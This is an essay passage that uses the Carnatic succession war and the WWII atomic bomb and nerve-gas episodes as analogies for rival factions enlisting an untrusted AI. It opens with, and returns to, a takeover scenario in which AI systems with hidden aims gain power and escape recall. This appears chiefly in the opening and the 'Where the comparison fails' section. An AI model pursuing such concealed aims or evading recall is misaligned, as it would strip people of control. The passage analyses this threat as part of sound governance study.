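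In both experiments, a strike removes the danger from the other player. Enlisting an untrusted AI doesn't make a faction safe, because the rival can still enlist it too and the AI is itself a danger. Real leaders therefore have a reason to hesitate that the volunteers lacked. But the volunteers knew the exact payoffs and could see that their partner had no motive to attack, and between a fifth and a half of them still struck first.

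## Rival claimants who called in European companies: the Carnatic, 1749–1754

Games like these end once each side has chosen. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used colonial history to imagine what might follow. His 2023 essay describes AI systems gradually coming to power as people hand them more of the economy, and asks why anybody would keep building them if they were on course to take over. He answers that native peoples understood the threat from Europeans and still invited them into their quarrels. A leader who was losing a civil war would offer the British a foothold in return for military aid. The other side then had to strike a deal with the French to keep pace, and after enough of these steps the whole country belonged to Europeans. "Everyone could see it happening", he writes, but they could not coordinate well enough to stop it. He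 thinks the United States might likewise use a few AIs in key areas to get ahead of China, that China might do the same, and that both might put off the question of whether the AIs are loyal.

The struggle over the succession in the Carnatic, a region of south-east India, fits Alexander's story well, though he names no particular war. One claimant hired the French East India Company and the other the English one, and by 1801 the English company ruled the region. The companies kept detailed records, so historians can work out who moved first and what he knew about his rival at the time.

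### Chanda Sahib hires the French

In theory, the Carnatic was a Mughal province whose governor, the nawab, answered to the viceroy of the Deccan, the larger territory inland, and the viceroy answered to the emperor in Delhi. By the 1740s both ties were weak. Three nawabs in a row had come from the same family, and a relative, Murtaza Ali Khan, had murdered the third. In 1743 the viceroy gave the post to an outsider, Anwaruddin. The displaced family still held forts and estates, and feared Anwaruddin would take them once he felt secure.

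Chanda Sahib, the family's ablest general, was then a prisoner of the Marathas, a Hindu power to the north-west. Henry Dodwell's *Dupleix and Clive* (1920), a history based largely on company records, traces his search for an army. By October 1744 his relatives were inviting the Marathas to invade. In 1745 he wrote to Joseph-François Dupleix, governor of the French settlement at Pondicherry, whose council agreed to lend him a lakh (100,000 rupees) as soon as money came from France, but none came. In 1746 the French took Madras from the English and defeated the nawab's army, which made their friendship more valuable. Dupleix later raised his offer to three lakhs.

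The Marathas released Chanda Sahib in 1748, at about the time the old viceroy of the Deccan died. The viceroy's son Nasir Jang seized the Deccan, and Chanda Sahib persuaded one of the viceroy's grandsons, Muzaffar Jang, to contest it. Early in 1749 Chanda Sahib agreed with Dupleix to repay the French company the wages of about 2,000 sepoys, Indian soldiers in European service, and to give it two districts near Pondicherry. Some 500 European and African troops marched with the sepoys. According to Dodwell, Dupleix sent this force to protect Chanda Sahib from his ally Muzaffar Jang and did not expect it to fight a battle.

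The invaders fought Anwaruddin at Ambur on 3 August 1749. History of War's *Battle of Ambur, 3 August 1749* gives the invaders 36,000 men and Anwaruddin 20,000. Anwaruddin might have held out in Arcot, his capital, until Nasir Jang sent help, but he marched out to meet them. The French infantry decided the battle, and Anwaruddin died. His younger son, Muhammad Ali, escaped south to the fortress of Trichinopoly.

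### Who acted on suspicion

Neither claimant enlisted Europeans pre-emptively. Chanda Sahib had been looking for foreign troops since 1745 because he wanted a throne, and nothing in Dodwell's account suggests that he thought Anwaruddin was about to hire the English. He was an unconditional enlister, though probably insecure as well as ambitious, since his family feared for its estates. He also fits Alexander's description of the leader who calls in foreigners because he is losing.

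Muhammad Ali knew that Chanda Sahib had French support, because French soldiers had just helped to kill his father. In the coalition game, his suspicion was at 100 per cent. He appealed to the English at Fort St David, their headquarters south of Pondicherry, and told them that Nasir Jang was already on his way with an army. Dodwell thinks Muhammad Ali made this up to encourage them. The English governor, Charles Floyer, sent him four guns and a few artillerymen in August, but also wrote to congratulate Chanda Sahib on his victory.

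Suspicion mattered most between the two companies. Chanda Sahib did not want to depend on the French alone. His son promised the English greater favours than the French would get, and Chanda Sahib himself twice proposed a meeting with Floyer. Dodwell thinks he probably hoped to balance the companies against each other, and that Dupleix may have provoked the English because he feared losing Chanda Sahib to them. In September, Muzaffar Jang granted the French the villages around Fort St David. Dupleix presented this as a tidying of boundaries, but the English saw a plan to cut them off from the inland weavers whose cloth they exported. They also learned that a priest related to Dupleix's wife was stopping provisions from entering Madras. Chanda Sahib had put the priest in charge of a district on the edge of the city.

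On 13 October Floyer's council resolved to send soldiers to Trichinopoly, with the sepoys among them disguised as men it had dismissed. According to Dodwell, the council's stated reasons were gratitude for Muhammad Ali's help in 1746 and confidence that Nasir Jang would soon crush the rebellion, but Dodwell thinks fear of encirclement made the policy unavoidable. An older article, *François Joseph Dupleix*, likewise says that Dupleix's policy "forced" the English to take up Muhammad Ali's cause.

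The English had some solid evidence for their fears, but they were not innocent themselves. A few months earlier they had tried to restore Shahji, a deposed raja, to the throne of Tanjore, a small kingdom to the south, in return for the fort of Devikottai and their expenses. When they found that nobody in Tanjore supported him, they took the fort, accepted terms from the reigning raja, and pensioned Shahji off. Dodwell sees no difference in principle between this bargain and Dupleix's.

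The spiral model describes the autumn of 1749 fairly well, since each company took precautions that alarmed the other, but it describes Dupleix poorly four years later. Just before peace talks in January 1754, he wrote to Charles de Bussy, his commander in the Deccan, that he did not want a settlement. As long as the English were busy in the Carnatic, they could not interfere with French plans further north.

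### From hired troops to creditors

The way the claimants paid the companies drew both deeper into the war. Chanda Sahib had little cash, so Dupleix raised three lakhs for his first campaign, one of them his own money, on the security of revenue from certain districts. But two men claimed the same province, so only the winner's grants and mortgages would be worth anything. The French could recover their money only if Chanda Sahib won, which gave them a reason to lend him more. By the spring of 1750 they had provided six lakhs and gained a few villages. The English were in the same position, because Muhammad Ali granted them some land that Muzaffar Jang had already granted to the French.

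| Helper and client | What the helper sought | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| French company, for Chanda Sahib and Muzaffar Jang | Wages of about 2,000 sepoys and two districts near Pondicherry | The districts, the port of Masulipatam and, after 1750, land expected to yield 3.5 lakhs a year |
| English company, for Muhammad Ali | Its expenses, and land to support its troops | Land around Fort St David and Madras, and later large claims on his revenue |
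| Kingdom of Mysore, for Muhammad Ali | Trichinopoly | Nothing, after which it joined the French |
| French company, for Murtaza Ali | Money and a garrison in his fortress | Five lakhs and no garrison |

Company servants also profited personally. After Ambur, the victors gave the French troops 50,000 rupees, promised their officers 140,000, and gave Dupleix, his wife and her relatives a village each. Such payments gave the French a reason to fight, but disputes over them could also weaken the army. By April 1750, Nasir Jang had arrived with a large army, and about 300 English soldiers had joined him. That month, thirteen French officers deserted because nobody would pay them a bonus. Chanda Sahib and the French retreated in the night, and Muzaffar Jang surrendered to his uncle.

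Dupleix was now willing to abandon either or both of his allies if Nasir Jang would leave. While negotiating with Nasir Jang, he plotted with three of Nasir Jang's discontented nobles. In December he accepted Nasir Jang's terms and wrote telling his commander not to attack, but the plotters had already given the signal. The French broke into the camp at dawn, one of the plotters shot Nasir Jang, and Muzaffar Jang became viceroy. He made Dupleix his deputy for all of India south of the river Kistna.

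Muhammad Ali fled back to Trichinopoly and opened talks with the French. He kept them talking for four months, through the harvest when he collected most of his revenue, and regularly told the English what the French said. He had told the English that he could no longer pay for the war, but they decided to support him anyway because they would not accept French supremacy.

In 1751 Chanda Sahib and the French advanced on Trichinopoly. Muhammad Ali had been urging an attack on Arcot to draw them off, and the English sent Robert Clive, a young captain who had come to India as a clerk. Clive took the city with about 210 men and a few sepoys, while 3,000 of Chanda Sahib's troops withdrew. Chanda Sahib needed the district's revenue, so he had to send an army to recover it. Clive held the fort from early October until late November, when his 240 men fit to fight beat off an assault and the besiegers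 left.

The Marathas and Mysore then joined Muhammad Ali, and in the spring of 1752 the allies trapped Chanda Sahib and the French on an island in the river beside Trichinopoly. Chanda Sahib's troops, unpaid and hungry, deserted him, and many joined Clive. A Tanjorean general offered to help him escape. When the French commander asked for a hostage as security, the general replied that a hostage would make no difference if he meant to break his word, and swore oaths instead. He then seized Chanda Sahib, whose captors beheaded him on 14 June. The French force surrendered.

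In February 1750 Chanda Sahib could still forbid his French officers to storm a city, and Dodwell describes them at that stage as auxiliaries serving for hire. After he died in 1752, the war continued, and Dupleix seems to have considered making himself nawab. The French government recalled Dupleix in 1754, and his successor agreed a truce with the English that October and a provisional peace in December.

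### What the winner owed

Muhammad Ali remained nawab until he died in 1795. By the 1770s he ruled a much larger territory than his father had, using English troops and loans. Wibulsilp (2012), in *I am Nawab of Arcot*, describes how he ran up massive debts to the company and many private British lenders, and repeatedly had to hand over revenue from his lands to pay them. K. Rajayyan, an Indian historian whom Wibulsilp discusses, argued in 1966 that the later wars against Mysore and local chiefs increased these debts. The English appeared to be fighting to protect the nawab, but they kept the gains while he bore much of the cost. In 1801 the company annexed the Carnatic and administered it directly, though the family kept the title of nawab until 1855.

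Historians disagree about how much of this Muhammad Ali could have prevented. Rajayyan thought the company planned its conquest systematically. In 1984, N. S. Ramaswami credited the nawab with great diplomatic skill and stubborn resistance, but thought he could only delay the outcome. Wibulsilp objects that both tell the story mainly from the English side and make the nawab too passive. Her later doctoral thesis, *Nawabi Karnatak*, argues that throughout his reign he tried to stop the company from dominating him further while keeping the benefits of its support. He therefore understood the danger, at least once he was living with it, but he kept borrowing because the company's troops also protected him from other threats.

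### Why the claimants did not combine

Alexander's claim that everyone could see what was happening is too strong for 1749. The English council at Fort St David then commanded fewer than 800 Europeans. The Marathas had promised Chanda Sahib 30,000 men, killed one nawab in battle, and held Chanda Sahib captive for years. Both claimants must have seen their Indian neighbours as at least as dangerous as the companies. The companies also had no plan to rule the Carnatic. Dodwell writes that Dupleix no more aimed at political control there than the English did in Tanjore.

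Even with better foresight, the two men would have struggled to make a pact. Only one of them could hold the throne, and Chanda Sahib's army had killed Muhammad Ali's father and captured his brother. Promises carried little weight, since people said that Chanda Sahib had won Trichinopoly in 1736 by a false oath. Dupleix discussed a treaty between the claimants in May 1752, and on 13 June he offered to let Muhammad Ali keep Trichinopoly. But Chanda Sahib was by then a prisoner, and he was executed the next day.

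The companies found it easier to make peace with each other because they were trading businesses and could count the money the war was costing them. In 1753 French representatives went to London, ready to recognise Muhammad Ali as nawab under certain conditions. Directors on both sides favoured keeping their ships and settlements neutral if Britain and France went to war, but the British government refused.

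Some local rulers tried to keep the companies at a distance, with mixed results. Anwaruddin fought at Ambur without a company's support and died there. In July 1751 the governor of the fort at Valikondapuram refused to admit either army. After a fortnight the English stormed the town below but could not get into the citadel, and by the following year the governor had sided with them. Pratab Singh, the raja of Tanjore, settled with the English by giving up Devikottai. He then promised Chanda Sahib and the French 70 lakhs and paid as little of it as he could until Nasir Jang's approach made them leave. His kingdom survived the war, but by the 1770s Muhammad Ali held it.

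Murtaza Ali Khan, who had murdered the earlier nawab, came closest to recognising the danger of European support. Dupleix offered him the nawabship in 1753 because he was thought to be rich. He accepted the title, visited Pondicherry and paid five lakhs, but he realised that he might become a puppet and refused to let a French garrison into his fortress at Vellore. He could enforce this refusal because he controlled the gates. A year later he made peace with the English. He had lost money and gained little, but he fared better than Chanda Sahib.

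### Where the comparison fails

The Carnatic shows that when one faction openly enlists outside help, its rival will do the same. It is weaker evidence about factions that enlist help because of a rumour, since soldiers marching out of Pondicherry were far easier to detect than a password given to an AI. The companies were also rivals, so a ruler who disliked one company's terms could try the other, as Chanda Sahib, Muhammad Ali and Murtaza Ali all did. Two factions that turned to the same AI would not have that choice. Alexander suggests that all copies of one developer's model might share the same values and act as a single faction, in which case turning to different copies would not help either.

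The companies' aims were also easier to discern than an AI's would be. They wanted trade, revenue and security for their settlements, they bargained openly for villages and cash, and their employers in London and Paris could replace a governor who went too far. Nobody can be sure that an AI's stated aims are its real ones, or that its developers could recall it once it held power. But knowing the companies' aims protected the Carnatic only until those aims changed. A claimant who judged in 1749 that the companies wanted trade rather than territory would have been right, but his grandson would still have lost the country, because the companies learned from the war how profitable territory could be.

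The Carnatic struggle also took longer, with fifty-two years passing between Ambur and the annexation, whereas Alexander expects any comparable struggle with AI to be over in three or four. Muhammad Ali benefited from calling in the English. He defeated his rival, reigned for 46 years and left his heirs to face the worst consequences. Leaders who enlist an untrusted AI could lose power to it while still in office, which gives them a reason for caution that he did not have.

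## Suspecting a rival's secret weapon: the atomic bomb and nerve gas, 1939–1945

Unlike the claimants in the Carnatic, who could watch each other's European troops on the march, governments in the Second World War had to guess what their enemies' laboratories were doing. Twice they guessed wrong about a weapon that might have changed the war. In 1939 physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany was building an atomic bomb. Germany never seriously tried to build one, but their fear helped start the British and American bomb programmes. In 1943 one of Hitler's chemical experts told him that the Allies probably had nerve gas. They had none, and the mistake probably helped keep Germany from using its own.

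### What the physicists knew about Germany

In December 1938 the chemist Otto Hahn discovered in Berlin that neutrons could split a uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had been thinking since 1933 about a chain reaction, in which each split nucleus releases neutrons that split others, and he feared what Germany might do with one. In July 1939 he and Eugene Wigner visited Albert Einstein on Long Island. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it now controlled. According to Not Even Past, a history website, Szilard thought this could mean only that Germany was developing a bomb.

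The visit led to a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. In it, Einstein (1939) mentioned the halt in uranium sales and suggested it was because the son of Ernst von Weizsäcker, a senior official in the German foreign ministry, was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating some of the American work on uranium. Einstein also told Roosevelt that the United States lacked good uranium ore and hinted that the research needed money (Library of Congress, 2020). Roosevelt received the letter in October.

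This was thin evidence. A government about to start a war might hold on to any scarce mineral, and physicists in several countries were repeating the same experiments. But Szilard was partly right. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), which draws together the main histories of the bomb, recounts that German officials held a secret meeting on fission in April 1939 and that the war office began a secret project straight afterwards. The physicists were wrong, however, to assume that a German uranium project must be a bomb project.

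In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists who had left Germany, had even less evidence of a German bomb. Early in 1940 they estimated that a bomb would need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily, rather than the tons estimated earlier. They told the British government that no shelter would protect against such a weapon, and that the best response to a German bomb was to threaten to use a British one. They therefore urged Britain to start production quickly, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb. Frisch later explained that the idea was "reasonably obvious" and that some German scientists had very probably had it too.

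His reasoning was sensible but wrong. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) point out in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* that Frisch and Peierls had learned physics from many of the same teachers as the scientists in the German project. But nobody in Germany is known to have done the calculation that Frisch and Peierls finished in a few days.

For two years the fear of Germany had little effect on American policy. Roosevelt's uranium committee was slow and poorly funded, and the United States spent about 15 million dollars on the work before September 1942, compared with roughly 1.8 billion in the three years after. In July 1941 the British MAUD committee, which had followed up Frisch and Peierls's work, reported that a bomb was feasible. Churchill gave his approval that summer. Lyman Briggs, who headed the American committee, filed his copy without showing it to his scientists.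 Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and told the Californian physicist Ernest Lawrence what the report contained. Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, took it to Roosevelt that autumn, and the full American programme, the Manhattan Project, followed in 1942.

Americans had suspected Germany since 1939. In 1941 they became more confident that a bomb would work, which made a German monopoly look much worse. In the terms of the coalition game, this lowered the suspicion threshold without any news from Germany. The MAUD committee also made the bomb look cheap. It estimated that a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year would cost 20 million dollars. By Ord's reckoning, the American plants for the uranium bomb cost more than 40 times that.

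For many of the scientists, the fear was personal. *The atomic bomb* (2026), a history of the weapon, notes that many of those on the Manhattan Project were Jewish refugees from Nazi persecution, and that their experience gave the work a strong moral and emotional force. They understood better than most what a German victory would mean, but they could not know what their former colleagues were doing.

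### Could the bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer led a small group of physicists who met at Berkeley to discuss bomb design. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether an atomic explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago. Compton later recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

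The project therefore had to weigh its fear of Germany against the danger of the weapon itself. Refusing to build the bomb would not have removed that danger because, as Ord observes, a secret German programme could have caused the same disaster. Only a safety calculation could help either way.

The physicists made one quickly. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, told the science journalist John Horgan in a 1991 interview that he had found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". In the transcript, which Horgan (2015) published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe credits Teller with raising the question and putting a colleague, Emil Konopinski, to work on a fuller answer. In a 1946 report, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin concluded that hot air would always lose more energy by radiation than it gained from fusion.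 The report remained secret until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

The public first heard of the episode in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published a conversation with Compton. In her account, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

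There are good reasons to doubt this. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, argues in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that no meaningful calculation could have produced the figure. Konopinski and his co-authors had explained why the reaction should not spread, without estimating any probability. They did mention a "distant probability" that it might spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. Bethe told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. In the 1970s Bethe had written that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton, but in 2000 he suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton never corrected Buck's article.

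If so, we learn nothing about the air from the figure, only what risk a responsible official could say he had been willing to run. With about 2.3 billion people in the world, a chance of three in a million meant an expected loss of some 7,000 lives, not counting people yet to be born. Kent compares such risks with the rules that protect the public from radiation and concludes that, even on generous assumptions, the acceptable chance of global catastrophe would be about one in a thousand trillion a year.

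Suppose Compton thought the bomb would reduce the chance of a Nazi victory by ten percentage points. If the greatest risk of destroying the world he would accept was three in a million, as reported, he must have thought the world's destruction about 33,000 times as bad as a Nazi victory. Leaders in the coalition game who shared those values would not enlist the AI, however much they suspected the other side.

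Compton's question could also be answered, because physicists understood colliding nuclei well enough for a few people to show within months that the fear was baseless. No calculation of that kind can yet show whether an AI system is loyal. Even so, Ord is uneasy about how the nuclear check was done, since secrecy prevented outside review and the people doing the calculations wanted the bomb to go ahead. He points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which an American hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing.

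Hitler may have heard of the same danger. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, wrote in his memoirs that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, could not promise that a chain reaction would remain under control. Speer wrote that Hitler disliked the idea of ruling a planet that had become "a glowing star". Speer is an unreliable witness to his own conduct, and the records of the German project contain no evidence that this worry determined its outcome.

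### Reading the silence of the journals

Szilard had urged his colleagues since early 1939 to stop publishing their results. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused, but Enrico Fermi agreed to hold back his measurements of graphite, a material that slows neutrons in a reactor. In 1940 Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner to delay a paper on making the element now called plutonium, which offered a second route to a bomb. By the middle of that year American journals had stopped printing work on fission.

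Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron, so he had a particular interest in foreign publications on the subject. In 1942, while serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, he got hold of some recent foreign journals. According to the science news site Scientific Russia, he saw that articles on nuclear subjects had vanished and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon. He wrote to Stalin, urging him to resume nuclear research and build a bomb.

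Flerov was right, but the strength of his evidence depended on how likely the journals were to go silent on fission without a secret programme. Suppose he had already thought such a programme 30 per cent likely, and that it would certainly have silenced the journals. If there was only a 10 per cent chance of silence without one, the silence should have raised his estimate to 81 per cent. If ordinary wartime censorship had a 50 per cent chance of silencing them anyway, his estimate should have risen only to 46 per cent. Flerov's case was strong because fission had been one of the liveliest topics in physics, and the well-known people who worked on it had stopped publishing too.

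Stalin also had better sources. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent who was private secretary to a British minister, had sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, and by early 1942 several agents had reported that Britain, the United States and Germany were all working on a bomb. According to a note in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, this intelligence and Stalin's own scientists led him to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. Ord puts it at about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. The Soviet Union made its full effort only after Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work. Suspicion alone seems to have had no more effect on Stalin than on Roosevelt in 1939.

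Szilard's secrecy therefore revealed the project to the one country that was looking closely, and it is unclear how much it hindered Germany. Ord thinks that withholding Fermi's results probably forced the Germans to rely on heavy water, which came from a single vulnerable plant in Norway. Popp and colleagues cite newer research that found the German graphite really was too impure, so reading Fermi might not have helped. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's campaign in detail in 2015, judged its success limited or ambiguous at best.

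### A race with one runner

In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, the German authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time to be used in the war. The Army Ordnance Office, which had run the uranium project since the outbreak of war, handed it back to a civilian research council. By June 1942 Speer was convinced that an atomic bomb was not worth pursuing, and he backed the V-2 rocket instead. Popp and colleagues put the rocket's cost at two billion marks and the uranium project's wartime budget at about ten million.

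Historians disagree about whether the German scientists tried to build a bomb. Mark Walker, who has written the standard accounts, thinks the answer depends on what one means by trying. The German state never built the enormous factories that a bomb required, but he thinks the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues disagree that the scientists worked that hard. They describe an army report of February 1942 that summarized 140 secret papers and contained no serious work on how a bomb would explode. Heisenberg had written half a page on the subject, describing a runaway reactor. British intelligence secretly recorded the leading German scientists in captivity in 1945, and the recordings show how little they understood about the weapon when they heard about Hiroshima.

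Germany did not race to build an atomic bomb, largely because it saw no need to. After the fall of France in 1940, it seemed to be winning without new weapons. Popp and colleagues believe that Germany might just have been able to build a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a determined effort by the middle of that year, though they think success very unlikely. The German government also seems not to have known that it had a rival. Its intelligence service apparently missed American factories that interviewed hundreds of thousands of people for jobs. However, Ord reports that signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme, so a small spiral did begin.

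The Allies could have learned more than they did from Germany's published science. Popp and colleagues count about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic radiation that German scientists published openly during the war, many by the people a bomb project would have needed. This evidence against a German race for the bomb would have been hard to fake, because good physicists were scarce and a country in such a race could hardly have spared Heisenberg to edit a book on cosmic rays. Soviet scientists concluded from that book that Germany was not working on a bomb. Peierls followed the German literature for the British early in the war and found it reassuring.

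Any single German paper might be a trick. Klaus Fuchs, who was working for the British programme while spying for Moscow, examined a German article on separating uranium in late 1941. He thought it of little practical use but warned that it could be a "blind". In March 1944 Oppenheimer read a German paper on the decay of uranium whose authors seemed far behind, and he too warned that their ignorance might be feigned. The Americans probably never studied the German journals as a whole, though these would have been harder to fake than a single paper. Ord finds it surprising that Britain and the United States spied so little on the German programme, when fear of it was a main reason for their own.

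The Americans finally sent the Alsos mission, an army unit with the physicist Samuel Goudsmit as its scientific head, to follow the Allied armies across Europe and search for laboratories and scientists. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the official's son mentioned in Einstein's letter, had been teaching. Goudsmit read the papers left in his office and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near making one. Later searches supported this conclusion, and Alsos never found even a preliminary stage of bomb development.

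The first American test was still eight months away, and work on the bomb continued at full speed. More than half of the programme's money was spent in 1944 alone, and Popp and colleagues say that by then its cost and momentum ruled out stopping. The war with Japan gave it a new purpose. In 1945 Szilard heard another reason to continue from James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who said the project had cost two billion dollars and Congress would want to know what it had got for the money.

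Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, is usually described as the only scientist who left the project on grounds of conscience. In a 1985 essay he explained that he had begun work on the bomb in Britain because he believed only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using one. His wife was trapped in Poland and died there under the occupation. He recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, say over dinner at Los Alamos in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union.

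Rotblat thought most of his colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity, to see whether the theory was right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in Japan, and a few feared for their careers. He also came to doubt his own first reason, writing that a threat of retaliation would not have deterred Hitler, who in his last days might have ordered the destruction of London whatever it cost Germany. The *Virtual Tour* of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes Einstein as saying after the war that, had he known the Germans would fail, he "would have never lifted a finger".

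Ord nonetheless defends the race. He admits that it probably made a German bomb slightly more likely, but argues that it protected the Allies against the outcome they had most reason to fear, Hitler alone having a bomb. This seems right given what the Allies knew before Strasbourg. It is a much less persuasive reason for continuing afterwards, when they knew Germany had no bomb.

By then the race had also alarmed the Soviet Union. Britain and the United States had been buying up the world's uranium, and controlled about 90 per cent of the high-grade ore by the end of the war. Soviet intelligence learned of this in early 1945 and had good reason to see it as a move against the Soviet Union, although the three countries were still allies. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had foreseen the problem, and in 1944 he proposed telling the Soviets about the bomb before anyone used it, as a first step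 towards controlling it together. Roosevelt was receptive, but Churchill rejected the idea out of hand. Ord thinks the Allies would have lost little by making the offer, because spies had already given Moscow the secrets, though he doubts that anyone can say whether it would have prevented the arms race that followed.

### The gas that Germany thought it shared

Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German firm IG Farben, was looking for insecticides in 1936 when he made a compound so poisonous that the army took it over. The compound, later called tabun, was the first nerve gas. It blocks an enzyme that lets muscles relax after they contract, so a victim's breathing fails within minutes, and it can kill through the skin as well as the lungs. A secret factory at Dyhernfurth, in Silesia, mass-produced it from 1942, and by the end of the war Germany had about 12,000 tons. The Allies had large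 stocks of older gases such as mustard, but no nerve gas.

In May 1943, a few months after the German defeat at Stalingrad, Hitler asked Otto Ambros, a director of IG Farben and its expert on chemical weapons, what the Allies were capable of. Ambros replied that they could make more mustard gas than Germany. Hitler said that Germany alone had tabun. Ambros later said he had told Hitler there was good reason to think the Allies knew of it too, because chemists had described related compounds in print decades earlier and American journals had stopped mentioning them since the war began. He also warned Hitler that if Germany used tabun, the Allies would soon be able to make far more of it, and Hitler is said to have walked out.

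Ambros was reasoning like Flerov, but from weaker evidence. A common explanation for the gap is that American censors were protecting research on insecticides such as DDT, not a weapon. Still, he was not entirely wrong, since British chemists were testing related compounds, though these were much less deadly than tabun.

In 1943 Germany wrongly believed that its enemies had nerve gas, while the British made the opposite mistake. A German chemist captured in Tunisia that May described the new gas to his interrogators in some detail, but British experts did not take the report seriously. They understood what Germany had only in April 1945, when they opened captured shells.

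Ambros's mistake cannot explain why Germany held back before May 1943, while Hitler still believed only Germany had nerve gas. German commanders had other reasons for avoiding gas. They relied heavily on horses, which were hard to protect, and Allied bombers could reach German cities more easily every month. Even without nerve gas, Allied retaliation with mustard gas would have been terrible. Ambros is also a poor witness. He stood trial at Nuremberg after the war, where the court convicted him over the use of slave labour at Auschwitz, and it suited him to be seen as having discouraged a gas attack.

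But the temptation to use nerve gas was growing. Speer later said that some of Hitler's circle pressed for tabun in 1944, and the Allied landings in Normandy offered a new target. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground forces there, wrote afterwards that even a little persistent gas on Omaha Beach might have lost them their foothold. Hitler would have found the case for using tabun harder to resist if he had been sure that only Germany had nerve gas. The false suspicion that the Allies had it too probably contributed to German restraint, but is unlikely to have been the main cause.

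### Roosevelt's warning and the raid on Bari

On 8 June 1943, a few weeks after Ambros's meeting with Hitler, Roosevelt publicly promised that the United States would never use gas first. He also said that if any Axis country did, the Allies would retaliate at once throughout that country's territory. He thus gave an enemy that feared a gas attack no reason to strike first, while warning one that hoped to gain from gas of the consequences. His statement also made it less important whether the Allies had nerve gas, since they had promised to use whatever gas they did have.

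The policy depended on knowing who had used gas, which could be hard to establish. On the night of 2 December 1943 German bombers attacked the crowded harbour at Bari, in southern Italy, and sank 17 Allied ships. One of them, the American freighter *John Harvey*, was carrying some 2,000 mustard bombs, which the Allies had shipped in secret so that they could retaliate quickly if Germany used gas. The mustard mixed with oil on the water and drifted over the town as vapour. Almost everyone who knew about the cargo had died, so doctors treated hundreds of burned and blinded sailors without knowing the cause. Over 600 servicemen suffered mustard poisoning and more than 80 of them died, but nobody properly counted the casualties among the townspeople.

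Anyone who saw the wards would reasonably have suspected that the Germans had dropped gas. Under Roosevelt's stated policy, a German gas attack would have called for full retaliation. Stewart Alexander, an American army doctor sent to investigate, recognised the effects of mustard gas and marked on a plan of the harbour where each victim had been. The deaths clustered around the *John Harvey*. Divers then brought up a fragment of bomb casing, which proved to be American.

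The Allies kept the cause secret, partly because they feared that Germany would take the shipment as proof that they were about to use gas, and would strike first. A mustard bomb kept only for retaliation looks the same as one meant for a first strike. Churchill had the British records changed to hide the mention of mustard. German radio reportedly mocked the Allies for gassing themselves, so Germany may well have known, but it still did not use gas. In February 1944 the American chiefs of staff admitted the accident and repeated that the Allies would not use gas first.

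In July 1944, seven months after Bari, Churchill wanted to use gas first. German flying bombs were falling on London, and he asked his military chiefs for a cold-blooded study of gassing Germany. They advised against it, largely because Germany would reply in kind, but they did not know that the reply could include tabun.

### Why the two suspicions had opposite effects

Frisch and Peierls believed that the only side with an atomic bomb could impose any terms it liked. Nobody in 1943 believed this about gas. Armies had used it throughout the First World War without it winning the war for them, and soldiers now carried masks. Tabun might have brought a great local success, but most of the war would still have been left to fight.

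The ability to retaliate made the bigger difference. A country without an atomic bomb could not answer one, so suspecting that the enemy was ahead gave it a reason to hurry. A country with gas shells and bombers could answer a gas attack within days, so it could wait and see, as Jervis says a state can when it would survive being cheated. Governments did use these weapons when the victim could not reply in kind. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, Japan used gas in China, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

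Alsos reached Strasbourg and learned the truth about the German bomb program only after the Americans had spent most of the money on their own, and Allied chemists identified tabun only weeks before Germany surrendered. Ignorance about gas did little harm, because neither side's safety depended on guessing correctly what the other had. The Allies' safety did seem to depend on guessing correctly about the bomb, and underestimating the German program might have been fatal.

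The deterrence model describes the nerve gas case better. Hitler wanted conquest, but the retaliation he expected held him back, and Ambros's mistake made him expect worse. But Roosevelt's promise not to use gas first fits the spiral model, and it may have mattered just as much, since each side had reason to fear the other's stocks.

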